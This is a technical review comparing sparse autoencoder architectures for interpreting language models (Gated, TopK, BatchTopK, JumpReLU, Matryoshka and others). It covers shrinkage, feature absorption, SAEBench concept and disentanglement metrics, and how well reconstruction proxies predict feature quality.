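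In a hypothetical example, an SAE with four latents processes two tokens. Its pre-activations are 5.0, 3.0, 2.0 and 0.3 on token A, and 4.0, 0.4, 0.2 and −1.0 on token B.

| Rule | Activations on token A | Activations on token B | Active in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.0, 3.0, 2.0, 0.3 | 4.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 7 |
| TopK, *k* = 2 | 5.0, 3.0, 0, 0 | 4.0, 0.4, 0, 0 | 4 |
| BatchTopK, *k* = 2 | 5.0, 3.0, 2.0, 0 | 4.0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
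| JumpReLU, thresholds 1, 1, 2.5, 1 | 5.0, 3.0, 0, 0 | 4.0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

ReLU lets through several weak activations that may be just interference from other features. TopK removes most of them but has to keep a second latent on token B, where only one is clearly active. BatchTopK drops that second latent and keeps an additional one on token A instead.

### Gated SAEs and shrinkage

The L1 penalty of the standard SAE makes its activations too small, a defect called shrinkage. Suppose that a feature is present with strength $a$ and the SAE already has the right dictionary vector for it, of length 1. If the latent's activation is $f$, the loss is

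$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f,$$

which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. For $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the SAE returns 0.5 when it could have returned exactly 1. One latent is active either way, so the SAE has given up accuracy without becoming any sparser.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the encoder both detects which latents are active and estimates how strongly. Detection needs a sparsity penalty, but for the estimate the penalty is only a source of bias. Their encoder therefore computes two pre-activations for each latent:

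$$\tilde f(x) = \mathbb{1}[\pi_{\text{gate}}(x) > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{mag}}(x)).$$

The left-hand factor is a gate that is either 0 or 1, and the right-hand factor sets how strongly the latent activates. For a given latent, both factors use the same direction and differ only in scale and offset, so the encoder has few extra parameters.

A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 provides no gradient for training. The researchers therefore apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of $\pi_{\text{gate}}$ and add a loss term that measures how well those values reconstruct the activation through a copy of the decoder. Training doesn't update the copy through this term, which keeps the penalty from distorting the dictionary. When they let the term change the decoder, performance fell.

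"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" compares Gated and standard SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Because a Gated SAE can take up to 50% more compute to train, it gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents. The Gated SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered at every site tested, and at many sites they needed only half the L0 to recover the same share of the model's loss. Some of this gain may be easy to get without gating. The paper notes that standard SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents, which raise L0 but add little to the reconstruction, and that these could be pruned after training.

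In a blinded study of interpretability, five raters judged 150 latents from SAEs on Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from SAEs on Gemma-7B. Half the latents for each model came from Gated SAEs. Raters looked for an explanation of each latent, mainly of its strongest activations, and marked the latent as interpretable ("Yes", worth 2), maybe interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0). The researchers paired ratings with the same model, layer, site and rater. Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a one-sided p-value of 0.060. The interval was −0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia alone and −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma alone.

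The researchers concluded that Gated latents are at least comparably interpretable and possibly more so. The upper end of the interval, 0.26, is only 13% of the two-point scale. Halving L0 is a large change on the frontier, but this result suggests that an equally large change in interpretability is unlikely. The study provides little evidence about absorption because the raters concentrated on strong activations.

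### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK removes shrinkage by dropping the penalty. The loss is just the squared error, and the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing *k*. With 32,768 latents on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that TopK had a better frontier than ReLU SAEs and a comparable one to Gated SAEs. Its lead over ReLU widened as the dictionaries grew. When they spliced the reconstructions back into the model, TopK's advantage in predicting the next token was larger than its advantage in squared error.

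"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" also measured the latents in three ways that don't depend on reconstruction. The first used 61 labelled classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language. For each task, the paper fitted a separate classifier to every latent and recorded the lowest loss. TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU SAEs, and both did much better than single coordinates of the residual stream.

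For the second, they generated explanations with Neuron to Graph, an automatic method that takes little compute. It takes text that activates a latent, cuts it to the shortest ending that still activates the latent, and checks which of the remaining tokens can be replaced with a wildcard. The resulting patterns are the explanation. They measured its precision (how often the latent fires where the pattern appears) and its recall (how many of the latent's activations the pattern covers). At similar L0, recall for TopK was more than 1.5 times that for ReLU, and precision was more than 0.9 times that for ReLU. They took this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. The method can express only short token patterns, though, so it is a poor test of latents for abstract concepts.

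The third was ablation sparsity, which measures whether switching off a latent changes the model's predictions for only a few tokens or for many. Within the TopK family, except at extreme L0 values, a higher L0 improved ablation sparsity and the classification results but made the token-pattern explanations worse.

TopK's own defect is that it uses the same number of latents on every token, however much there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) corrects this by selecting latents across a whole batch, so the number can vary from token to token. Trained on GPT-2 small, BatchTopK used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The tokens with very few active latents included the start-of-text marker, which carries little information. After training, a single global threshold replaces the batch selection, so that a token's latents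 don't depend on the other tokens in its batch.

BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, it also had lower squared error than JumpReLU at all three values of *k* (16, 32 and 64). It damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU at *k* = 16 but more at 32 and 64, so the better architecture at those two values depended on the fidelity metric.

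Bussmann and colleagues expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the architectures are so similar. This is plausible, but they did not assess human interpretability. Later work adopted the design anyway, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE it trains.

### JumpReLU

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) replaced the L1 penalty with a penalty on L0. A latent keeps the full value of its pre-activation $\pi_i$ when that value exceeds the threshold $\theta_i$ and is zero otherwise, so the penalty doesn't shrink active latents.

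The difficulty is again the gradient. On any single token, a tiny change in the threshold almost never switches a latent on or off, so the loss doesn't change. But the loss *averaged* over many tokens does, because some pre-activations always lie close to the threshold. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i(x) \mid \pi_i(x) = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

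$I_i$ measures how much the reconstruction error rises when a borderline activation disappears, $\lambda$ is the penalty saved, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is how common these activations are. The researchers estimate this from the tokens in a narrow window around the threshold. During training, the threshold settles where a borderline activation reduces the error by $\lambda$ on average. It therefore depends on how much a latent helps with reconstruction, and the formula has no term for whether the feature is present.

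Among SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs did less damage to the model's predictions than Gated SAEs at a given L0, and as much as or slightly less than TopK SAEs.

Their rating study covered 81 SAEs, one for each combination of three architectures (Gated, TopK and JumpReLU), three layers, three sites within each layer, and three L0 values (near 20, 75 and 150). Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, for 405 ratings in total. For each latent, they saw examples from its whole range of activation, in random order, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether it mostly had a single meaning. The researchers drew 95% intervals around the share of each answer and found similar distributions for all three architectures.

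This study could easily have missed a real ten-point advantage in interpretability for one architecture over another. Each architecture received 135 ratings. If half of its latents were interpretable, the 95% interval would be about ±8 percentage points for that share and about ±12 points for the difference between two architectures. "Similarly interpretable" is therefore compatible with a moderate difference in either direction.

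In a much larger automated test, a language model described 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and then predicted their activations from the descriptions. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations rose slightly from Gated to JumpReLU, but the spread within each architecture was much larger than the gap between them. The language model made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the descriptions, so the test doesn't show whether the descriptions hold for new text.

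### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do. *Jumping Ahead* found these latents harder to interpret than others, although they became more interpretable in sparser SAEs. The difference between architectures is less consistent for latents that fire on over 1% of tokens, and Gated SAEs sometimes have more of them.

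These latents are rare. Fewer than 0.06% of an SAE's latents fired on over 10% of tokens, which is at most 78 in a dictionary of 131,072. But each one adds at least 0.1 to L0, so 78 of them would account for at least 7.8 of the latents active on an average token, and far more if they fired on half of all tokens. Someone reading the SAE's description of a text would therefore see them often.

The rating studies almost never include these dense, obscure latents. In a random sample of 135 latents, the chance of drawing even one is at most about 8%. An architecture could therefore gain reconstruction accuracy from a few dozen of them without any change in its average rating. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues made this criticism in Google DeepMind's March 2025 progress update, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They explored weighting each latent's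 interpretability score by how often it fires. The weighted average describes the latents a reader encounters, whereas the usual average counts a latent that fires once in a million tokens as much as one that fires on every other token.

In the same update, they modified JumpReLU's sparsity penalty to remove high-frequency latents and evaluated the resulting SAEs on reconstruction at fixed sparsity, interpretability, and how often the latents fired. Reconstruction is important here because Rajamanoharan and colleagues had suggested in a footnote to the JumpReLU paper that removing these latents might push JumpReLU's frontier back towards that of Gated SAEs, which could already be close to the best possible without high-frequency latents. If so, part of JumpReLU's advantage over Gated SAEs comes from the latents that people find hardest to interpret.

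### Matching pursuit and more expressive encoders

All the encoders so far compute every pre-activation at once, with one matrix multiplication. Such a simple encoder may not be able to find the right latents, which is a reason to try a more powerful one. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, a classical method that selects latents one at a time. At each of *k* steps, it picks the dictionary vector that best matches what remains of the activation, then subtracts that vector's contribution.

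Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested matching pursuit SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. They trained five architectures, each with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45. The matching pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance, but their dictionary vectors matched the true features poorly, and their latents did not reliably detect when those features were present.

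Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the dimension of the activations from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Features overlap more in a smaller space, which should make reconstruction harder. As the overlap increased, explained variance fell for the other architectures but rose for matching pursuit, even though its match with the true features got worse. They concluded that matching pursuit lowers its error by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

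A rough calculation shows why this is easier in a small space. Suppose the residual after a few steps is essentially a random vector, and the dictionary consists of 4,096 random directions. The best match removes about 1.7% of the residual's squared length in 768 dimensions, but about 5% in 256. Matching pursuit can repeat this, and the error keeps falling whether or not the latents it picks correspond to features that are present. This is a milder form of the problem with a dictionary that has a latent for every direction. A one-step encoder has less opportunity to do this, because it doesn't compute what remains before choosing each latent.

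This is the clearest case so far of an architecture that reconstructs better at a given sparsity but recovers features less well. The pattern held across different correlations, firing rates and hierarchy depths. But the evidence comes from artificial data in which every feature is a single direction, and it covers only one algorithm. A stronger encoder might still help if it were guided by something other than reconstruction error. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) proposes a method that alternates between inferring activations and updating the dictionary, and measures how well the method recovers the benchmark's known features.

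### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, went in the opposite direction and added a constraint that makes reconstruction harder. They put the latents in a fixed order and trained several nested dictionaries at once. In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, and so did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. The loss is the sum of the errors:

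$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is a standard term that keeps latents from going permanently silent. The early latents have to do well without the later ones, so they tend to represent general concepts, and the later ones can specialise.

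The earlier example of a parent feature on 10% of tokens and its child on 4% shows how this helps. If the smallest dictionary contains only the parent's latent, its squared error on tokens with both features is 1 when the latent fires, since only the child is missing, and 2 when it does not fire. Absorption would therefore raise this dictionary's average error from 0.04 to 0.08. A standard SAE has no such term in its loss, so absorption does not raise its loss.

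Bussmann and colleagues saw this difference in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent for that name fired instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a general latent for female words and a separate one for "Lily".

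On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance and a BatchTopK SAE explained 72%. The Matryoshka SAE's squared error was about 7% higher, so judged by reconstruction at a given L0, it would look like a slightly worse architecture. But its absorption rate on first-letter features was 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK. It also needed only one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK split the same information across three. At higher L0, the two degraded the model's predictions about equally, which suggests that some of the variance the Matryoshka SAE missed had little effect on those predictions.

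The two SAEs had about the same automated interpretability scores, even though one had ten times as much absorption as the other. This confirms that the score is nearly insensitive to absorption. The similar ratings for Gated, TopK and JumpReLU latents in earlier studies therefore do not rule out large differences in absorption.

The nested loss may also lead a small dictionary to mix features, because it can't give each one its own latent. In the parent and child example, if the single latent's direction can tilt towards the child, the smallest dictionary's error is lowest at a tilt of about 27°, where it is 0.020 instead of 0.04. Including larger dictionaries in the sum reduces the pressure to mix the features, since they have room for both, but doesn't remove it. In Bussmann and colleagues' own artificial test, the learned directions had only small traces of each other's features, which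 is fairly reassuring. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also doesn't guarantee the same useful latents from one training run to the next. Training with five nested dictionaries also took about 50% longer.

### Picking the winner by its proxy score

A Goodhart effect also arises when researchers try many SAE variants and keep the one with the best proxy score, even if none of them exploits the metric as matching pursuit does.

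Suppose that a team tries ten variants of an architecture. Let $X$ be a variant's score on the frontier and $Y$ the quality of its features, both in standard deviations from the average variant. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, then

$$Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\, Z,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $X$. The expected maximum of ten independent draws of $X$ is 1.54. Selecting on $X$ gives no information about $Z$, so the winner's expected quality is $1.54\rho$. With a correlation of 0.3, the winner is 1.54 standard deviations above average on the proxy but only 0.46 above average on the target. There is also roughly a one in three chance that its features are *worse* than the average variant's.

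Trying more variants widens the gap between the winner's gains on the proxy and on the target. With 100 variants, the winner is expected to score 2.51 standard deviations above average on the proxy but only 0.75 above average on the target. Selection also weakens the correlation, which falls from 0.3 to about 0.19 among published variants if only the better half on the proxy are published. A comparison of published architectures could then find almost no relationship between reconstruction and feature quality, even if there was a modest one among all the variants researchers tried.

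The 0.3 is only an illustration, and the true correlation could be higher or lower. The model may also overstate the proxy's usefulness, because it assumes a positive correlation over the whole range. Under that assumption, picking the variant with the best proxy score improves the target on average, though by less than the proxy suggests. With matching pursuit, the relationship reverses at the top of the range. Relying on the proxy can also lead to the opposite error of rejecting a good variant. A team that kept only the variant with the best frontier would have discarded Matryoshka SAEs.

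The best defence of the new architectures is that their designers did not search blindly. They identified specific defects and repaired them. Shrinkage makes the SAE report the wrong strength for a feature, which is bad for almost any use, and a fixed number of latents per token is a poor assumption about language. An improvement on the frontier that comes from such a repair is likelier to be real than one that comes from trying random changes. There is some direct support for this in TopK's better classification results and its higher recall for explanations. In a version of SynthSAEBench with a deeper hierarchy, the standard SAE was also poor on every metric, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU did better on both reconstruction and features. (When the strength of each feature varied widely, however, the standard SAE matched the true directions best.)

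This defence works better for the move away from the standard SAE than for the later competition among TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which all avoid shrinkage. Even for the first move, it accounts for only part of the gain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained standard SAE, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent's strength. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE. They inferred that most of the improvement came from better directions, meaning directions that reconstruct the activations with less error at a given L0. Whether those directions also match the model's features more closely is disputed.

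## How proxy rankings compare with concept and disentanglement scores in SAEBench

The papers that introduced the new architectures used different models, layers and rating schemes, so their results are hard to combine into one ranking. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to compare architectures under equal conditions. They trained more than 200 SAEs and scored them on eight metrics. Two of these, loss recovered and automated interpretability, need no labelled concepts. The other six test whether latents match human-labelled concepts, or whether editing a few latents changes one concept without changing others. If the sparsity–fidelity frontier were a good guide to feature quality, the architectures with the best frontiers would also do well on these six.

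The suite covers seven architectures: ReLU (the standard SAE), Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and p-annealing, which starts training with an L1 penalty and gradually changes it to approximate a count of active latents. Karvonen and colleagues trained each architecture at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They targeted six L0 values between 20 and 640, but a sparsity penalty controls L0 only approximately, so the actual values range from 20 to about 1,000. All the SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for the widest dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, where the architectures differ most.

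### Tests of whether latents match concepts

Sparse probing in SAEBench uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The tasks include identifying the profession in a biography, the sentiment of an Amazon review, the language of a European Parliament transcript, the programming language of a file and the topic of a news article. Each task works like this:

1. Take 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut each to 128 tokens, and average every latent's activation over the tokens of each text.
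2. Pick the *k* latents whose averages differ most between texts with the concept and texts without it.
3. Train a logistic regression on those latents alone and measure its accuracy on the test texts.

The main results use *k* = 1, so an SAE scores poorly if it spreads the concept over several latents or mixes it with something else in one latent.

The absorption score extends the first-letter test of Chanin and colleagues. As before, a linear probe on the whole activation vector defines a direction for each letter. The main latent for a letter is the one that does best at one-latent probing. Other latents join it as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, so that the test doesn't count a letter as absorbed when the SAE has merely split it across several latents. Then, for each test token that the probe classifies correctly, the test adds up how much the main latents contribute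 along the probe's direction ($C_{\text{main}}$) and how much other latents contribute ($C_{\text{other}}$):

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{C_{\text{other}}}{C_{\text{other}} + C_{\text{main}}}.$$

If the main latents contribute 6 and the others 3, absorption on that token is 0.33. It is 1 if the main latents are inactive and 0 if they account for everything the probe detects. The final score is the average over tokens, and the plots show one minus that average so that higher is better.

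Unlike the original count, this formula includes cases where the main latent still fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed feature. It also works in later layers, where switching off a latent no longer affects the model's spelling because the model has already moved the information to another token. However, with the published settings, even a tiny positive contribution from an unrelated latent counts as absorption, so some of the score may come from ordinary interference between directions.

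### Tests of whether concepts can be edited separately

RAVEL, an existing benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether an edit can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, after the edit the model should complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan" but still name French as the language of Paris. The SAE encodes the last token of "Paris" and of "Tokyo", and a mask selects which latent activations to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The decoder turns the result back into an activation vector, which replaces the original Paris vector while the model completes the sentence. The *cause* score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the *isolation* score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The RAVEL score is their average.

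SAEBench applies this to cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel Prize winners (country of birth, field and gender). It trains the mask on 7,000 examples and tests it on 3,000. A supervised method that learns its own directions scored 0.87, a rough guide to what is achievable. Since the mask can combine many latents, an SAE can do well on RAVEL without having one latent per attribute.

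Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is stricter about this. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, derived it from SHIFT, a method in which a person reads the latents behind a classifier's decisions and removes those that are irrelevant to the task. In the version used for SAEBench, no person is necessary:

1. Train a linear classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier picks up gender as well as profession.
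2. Train a second probe to detect gender, and rank the latents by how much they contribute to its output.
3. Set the top latents to zero, 20 of them in the main results.
4. Test the professor–nurse classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses.

The contribution of latent $a$ in step 2 is

$$I(a) = (\mathbf{d}_a \cdot \mathbf{P})\,(\bar a_{\text{pos}} - \bar a_{\text{neg}}),$$

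where $\mathbf{d}_a$ is the latent's decoder direction, $\mathbf{P}$ is the weight vector of the gender probe, and $\bar a_{\text{pos}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{neg}}$ are the latent's average activations for the two genders. Because the probe is linear, this is exactly the latent's share of the gap in the probe's average output between the genders. The ranking uses its absolute value, since a latent can push in either direction. A latent that fires equally often and equally strongly for both genders gets a contribution of zero.

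The score is the fraction of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced set, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the edit, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession without the bias. If these are 60%, 74% and 95%, the score is 14/35 = 0.40. To score well, an SAE must have most of the gender information in a few latents that don't also encode profession. SAEBench averages the score over four pairs of professions, with gender as the bias, and four pairs of product categories, with the review's sentiment as the bias.

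Leaving out human judgment of the latents seems to do little harm. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) also had a language model filter the selected latents for interpretability, and scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased dataset. It trains one probe for each of five professions, such as accountant or dentist, and for each of five product categories. It then sets the top latents for one class to zero and measures how much accuracy each probe loses. The score is the average loss for the class whose latents were zero, minus the average loss for the others. If the dentist probe drops from 95% to 75% and the other four each drop from 95% to 93%, the dentist latents earn 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. (The formula printed in both papers has the opposite sign, which would make good scores negative, but the plots treat higher as better.)

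SCR and TPP both add the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct back in after the edit. Any gender information in that part therefore survives, however well the latents separate gender from profession. RAVEL leaves this part out, so reconstruction errors can disturb the model's answers. An SAE with poor reconstruction is thus at some disadvantage in all three tests, which makes it more notable when such an SAE scores best.

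The unlearning score measures how much dangerous biology knowledge an edit can remove without affecting other knowledge. The test excludes latents that fire too often on Wikipedia text, selects the 10 or 20 remaining latents that fire most often on a biology corpus, and sets them to a negative value whenever they activate. It tries 16 variants of this edit, with different thresholds, numbers of latents and strengths. It then uses the variant that most reduces accuracy on the biology questions, among those that keep at least 99% accuracy on questions about subjects such as geography and American history. To reduce the effect of lucky guesses, the score uses only questions that the original model answers correctly regardless of the order of the options.

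### Rankings at the same width and L0

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK has the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of the gaps nearly disappear, but p-annealing and ReLU still score lower.

Matryoshka is fifth of seven in this ranking, but Karvonen and colleagues report that it performs best on five of the eight metrics at L0 values from 40 to 200: absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing. Their web page describes the sparse probing result as only near best. The margins are large on absorption and SCR, at 30% to 40%. The advantage often disappears above an L0 of 200.

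One misplaced architecture like this can make a proxy useless for picking the best architecture, even when the overall ranking looks fairly accurate. Suppose a concept metric puts Matryoshka first and keeps the other six in their frontier order. Its rank correlation with loss recovered would be 0.64, but a researcher who picked the architecture with the best frontier would choose BatchTopK, and even a shortlist of the top four would leave out Matryoshka.

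Gated SAEs have better loss recovered than p-annealing SAEs, but p-annealing SAEs consistently have less absorption. ReLU SAEs have the worst loss recovered, yet those with an L0 above 200 have the best one-latent probing scores in the suite. The ReLU result may matter less in practice, since people rarely use SAEs with so many active latents.

The remaining architectures (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and p-annealing) all came from attempts to improve reconstruction, and Karvonen and colleagues say that they are often difficult to tell apart on SAEBench's metrics. Either the differences in reconstruction among these five have little effect on the latents, or the effects are too small for the tests to detect. In both cases, there is no evidence that small gains on the frontier matter, so they are a poor basis for choosing among the five.

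One label-free measure does favour Matryoshka SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues computed each dictionary vector's highest cosine similarity with any other vector in the same dictionary, and the average was substantially lower for Matryoshka SAEs than for the others. They take a high average as a sign that latents combine several concepts, such as "red" and "triangle", and so share parts of their directions. The problem may therefore be the particular proxies researchers chose, rather than measuring dictionaries without labels.

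A later experiment, which changed the training data rather than the architecture, also found that reconstruction and probing scores did not move together. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) transformed the activations before the SAE encoded them, so that all directions were uncorrelated and had equal variance. They compared SAEs trained with and without this step on the same two models as SAEBench.

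| Metric | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| One-latent probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The TopK columns give the fairer comparison because each pair of TopK SAEs had the same L0, whereas the ReLU pairs shared only a penalty setting, which may produce a different L0 on whitened data. Among the TopK SAEs, whitening lowered both reconstruction measures and raised probing accuracy by more than five percentage points, but the changes in SCR and TPP were too small to distinguish from chance. So whitening seems to make single latents better at detecting concepts while making reconstruction somewhat worse, but the TopK results don't show that it makes concepts easier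 to edit separately.

### Wider dictionaries

As width increases from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rise for every architecture. Absorption gets worse for all architectures, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR also gets worse for most, but generally improves for Matryoshka. Someone who looked only at the first two metrics would therefore miss the ways in which wider dictionaries are worse.

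Karvonen and colleagues found the same trend in much larger dictionaries, the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have 16,000 to a million latents. On three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, loss recovered and automated interpretability rose with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is responsible. As a dictionary grows, a latent for a broad concept may split into several for narrower ones. Each narrow latent can be easier to describe, which would explain the better automated scores. But an edit limited to 20 latents then removes less of the broad concept.

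The SCR trend might arise simply because 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a large dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by varying the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500. They report that the non-hierarchical architectures still did worse at greater width, although the caption of their plot lists ReLU, along with Matryoshka, as improving. ReLU had the lowest scores at the start, so this exception doesn't make wide ReLU dictionaries a good choice. In the earlier test release of SAEBench, from December 2024, small TopK dictionaries were clearly better at a low L0 when edits were limited to a few latents. With up to 500 latents, neither small nor large dictionaries had a clear advantage. The disadvantage of width therefore depends partly on how many latents a user is willing to edit.

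Undertraining could also contribute to the decline in SCR. All SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, which is about 122,000 per latent in the smallest dictionaries and only 7,600 in the largest. Undertraining is a poor explanation for absorption, because Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increases with training time, so an undertrained dictionary should have less of it.

### The best L0 depends on the task

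Automated interpretability scores are usually best at a low L0. Loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL and TPP improve as L0 rises, and RAVEL and TPP are best at an L0 above 400, far outside the usual range. Sparse probing and SCR tend to peak at intermediate L0, and SCR is best between 20 and 200.

Sparsity is thus a misleading proxy for several of these properties. A lower L0 counts as an improvement on the frontier if reconstruction stays the same, but it usually comes with worse RAVEL and TPP scores. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into the same latent, which fits the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso produced in artificial data. A higher L0 could also raise the RAVEL score just by making the model's other answers more reliable, because the edited reconstruction replaces the whole activation.

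The difference between SCR and TPP is harder to explain, since both ablate latents and measure the effect on linear probes. Karvonen and colleagues call the difference confusing, and it is a reason not to treat "disentanglement" as one property with a single best L0. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, but someone who wanted only readable latents or only precise edits would choose a different L0.

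These trends also affect how to interpret any correlation between reconstruction and the concept scores, because the sign depends on what varies among the SAEs:

| Change | Loss recovered | Automated interpretability | Absorption | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher L0 | Better | Usually worse | Better | Peaks at 20–200 | Better |
| Wider dictionary, most architectures | Better | Better | Worse | Worse | Worse in Gemma Scope |
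| Matryoshka instead of BatchTopK, L0 40–200 | Slightly worse | About the same | Better | Better | Better |

A study that pooled SAEs with very different L0 values would probably find that SAEs with higher loss recovered also have lower absorption and higher TPP, because all three improve with L0. That correlation would be little help to a researcher choosing a width, or an architecture at a fixed L0, because in those comparisons the SAE with better reconstruction can have worse absorption or TPP.

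### Where the proxies agree with the other scores

SAEBench also contains evidence in favour of the proxies. ReLU SAEs have the worst loss recovered, and every other architecture beats them on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. A researcher who rejected ReLU SAEs because of their poor frontier would therefore have chosen correctly for most uses. The exceptions are one-latent probing at a high L0 and unlearning, where ReLU SAEs perform about as well as the others.

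In the December 2024 release, however, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues presented this as an example of harm from optimising the frontier, since researchers had adopted the new architectures for their reconstruction and got more absorption as a result. Karvonen and colleagues then improved the training of their ReLU SAEs, and in the new suite ReLU had the most absorption of all. They attribute the earlier result to the old ReLU SAEs having a large share of latents that never activated. This makes sense because a dictionary with many dead latents is effectively narrower, and narrower dictionaries have less absorption.

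One of the most striking early counterexamples to the proxies came from a badly trained baseline. The Matryoshka result is less open to this objection because Bussmann and colleagues trained their SAEs with the same data ordering and hyperparameters as the baselines. BatchTopK was the strongest of those baselines on reconstruction.

Sparse dictionaries also do better than other methods in coarse comparisons. On automated interpretability, Gemma Scope SAEs clearly beat individual neurons, principal components and the raw coordinates of the residual stream. On one-latent probing, every SAE in the suite beat the best single coordinate, which had an accuracy of 0.65. These comparisons are stronger evidence for the value of sparsity than for that of reconstruction, because keeping all the principal components reconstructs the activations perfectly, but with an L0 about equal to the dimension of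 the activations, which is 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B.

The evidence that large differences on the frontier carry over to other metrics comes mostly from one architecture, ReLU. P-annealing is second to last on loss recovered and stays behind at moderate L0 values, where most of the others converge, yet it has less absorption than Gated and is hard to distinguish from the newer architectures overall. An architecture can therefore be noticeably worse at reconstruction without being correspondingly worse on other metrics. ReLU may do badly on both kinds of test because of specific defects, such as shrinkage and many weak activations, rather than because of poor reconstruction itself.

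### Limits of the evidence

The main limitation is that the case for Matryoshka depends heavily on one layer of one model. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka has no advantage on SCR, and the patterns for TPP, sparse probing and absorption also differ substantially from those on Gemma, though the reconstruction trends are the same. Karvonen and colleagues think the results differ because such a small model represents professions, demographics and spelling only weakly, leaving less for an SAE to separate. This is plausible, but Matryoshka's advantage could still be specific to the Gemma layer they chose. They also say the advantage may be smaller or absent in narrower dictionaries.

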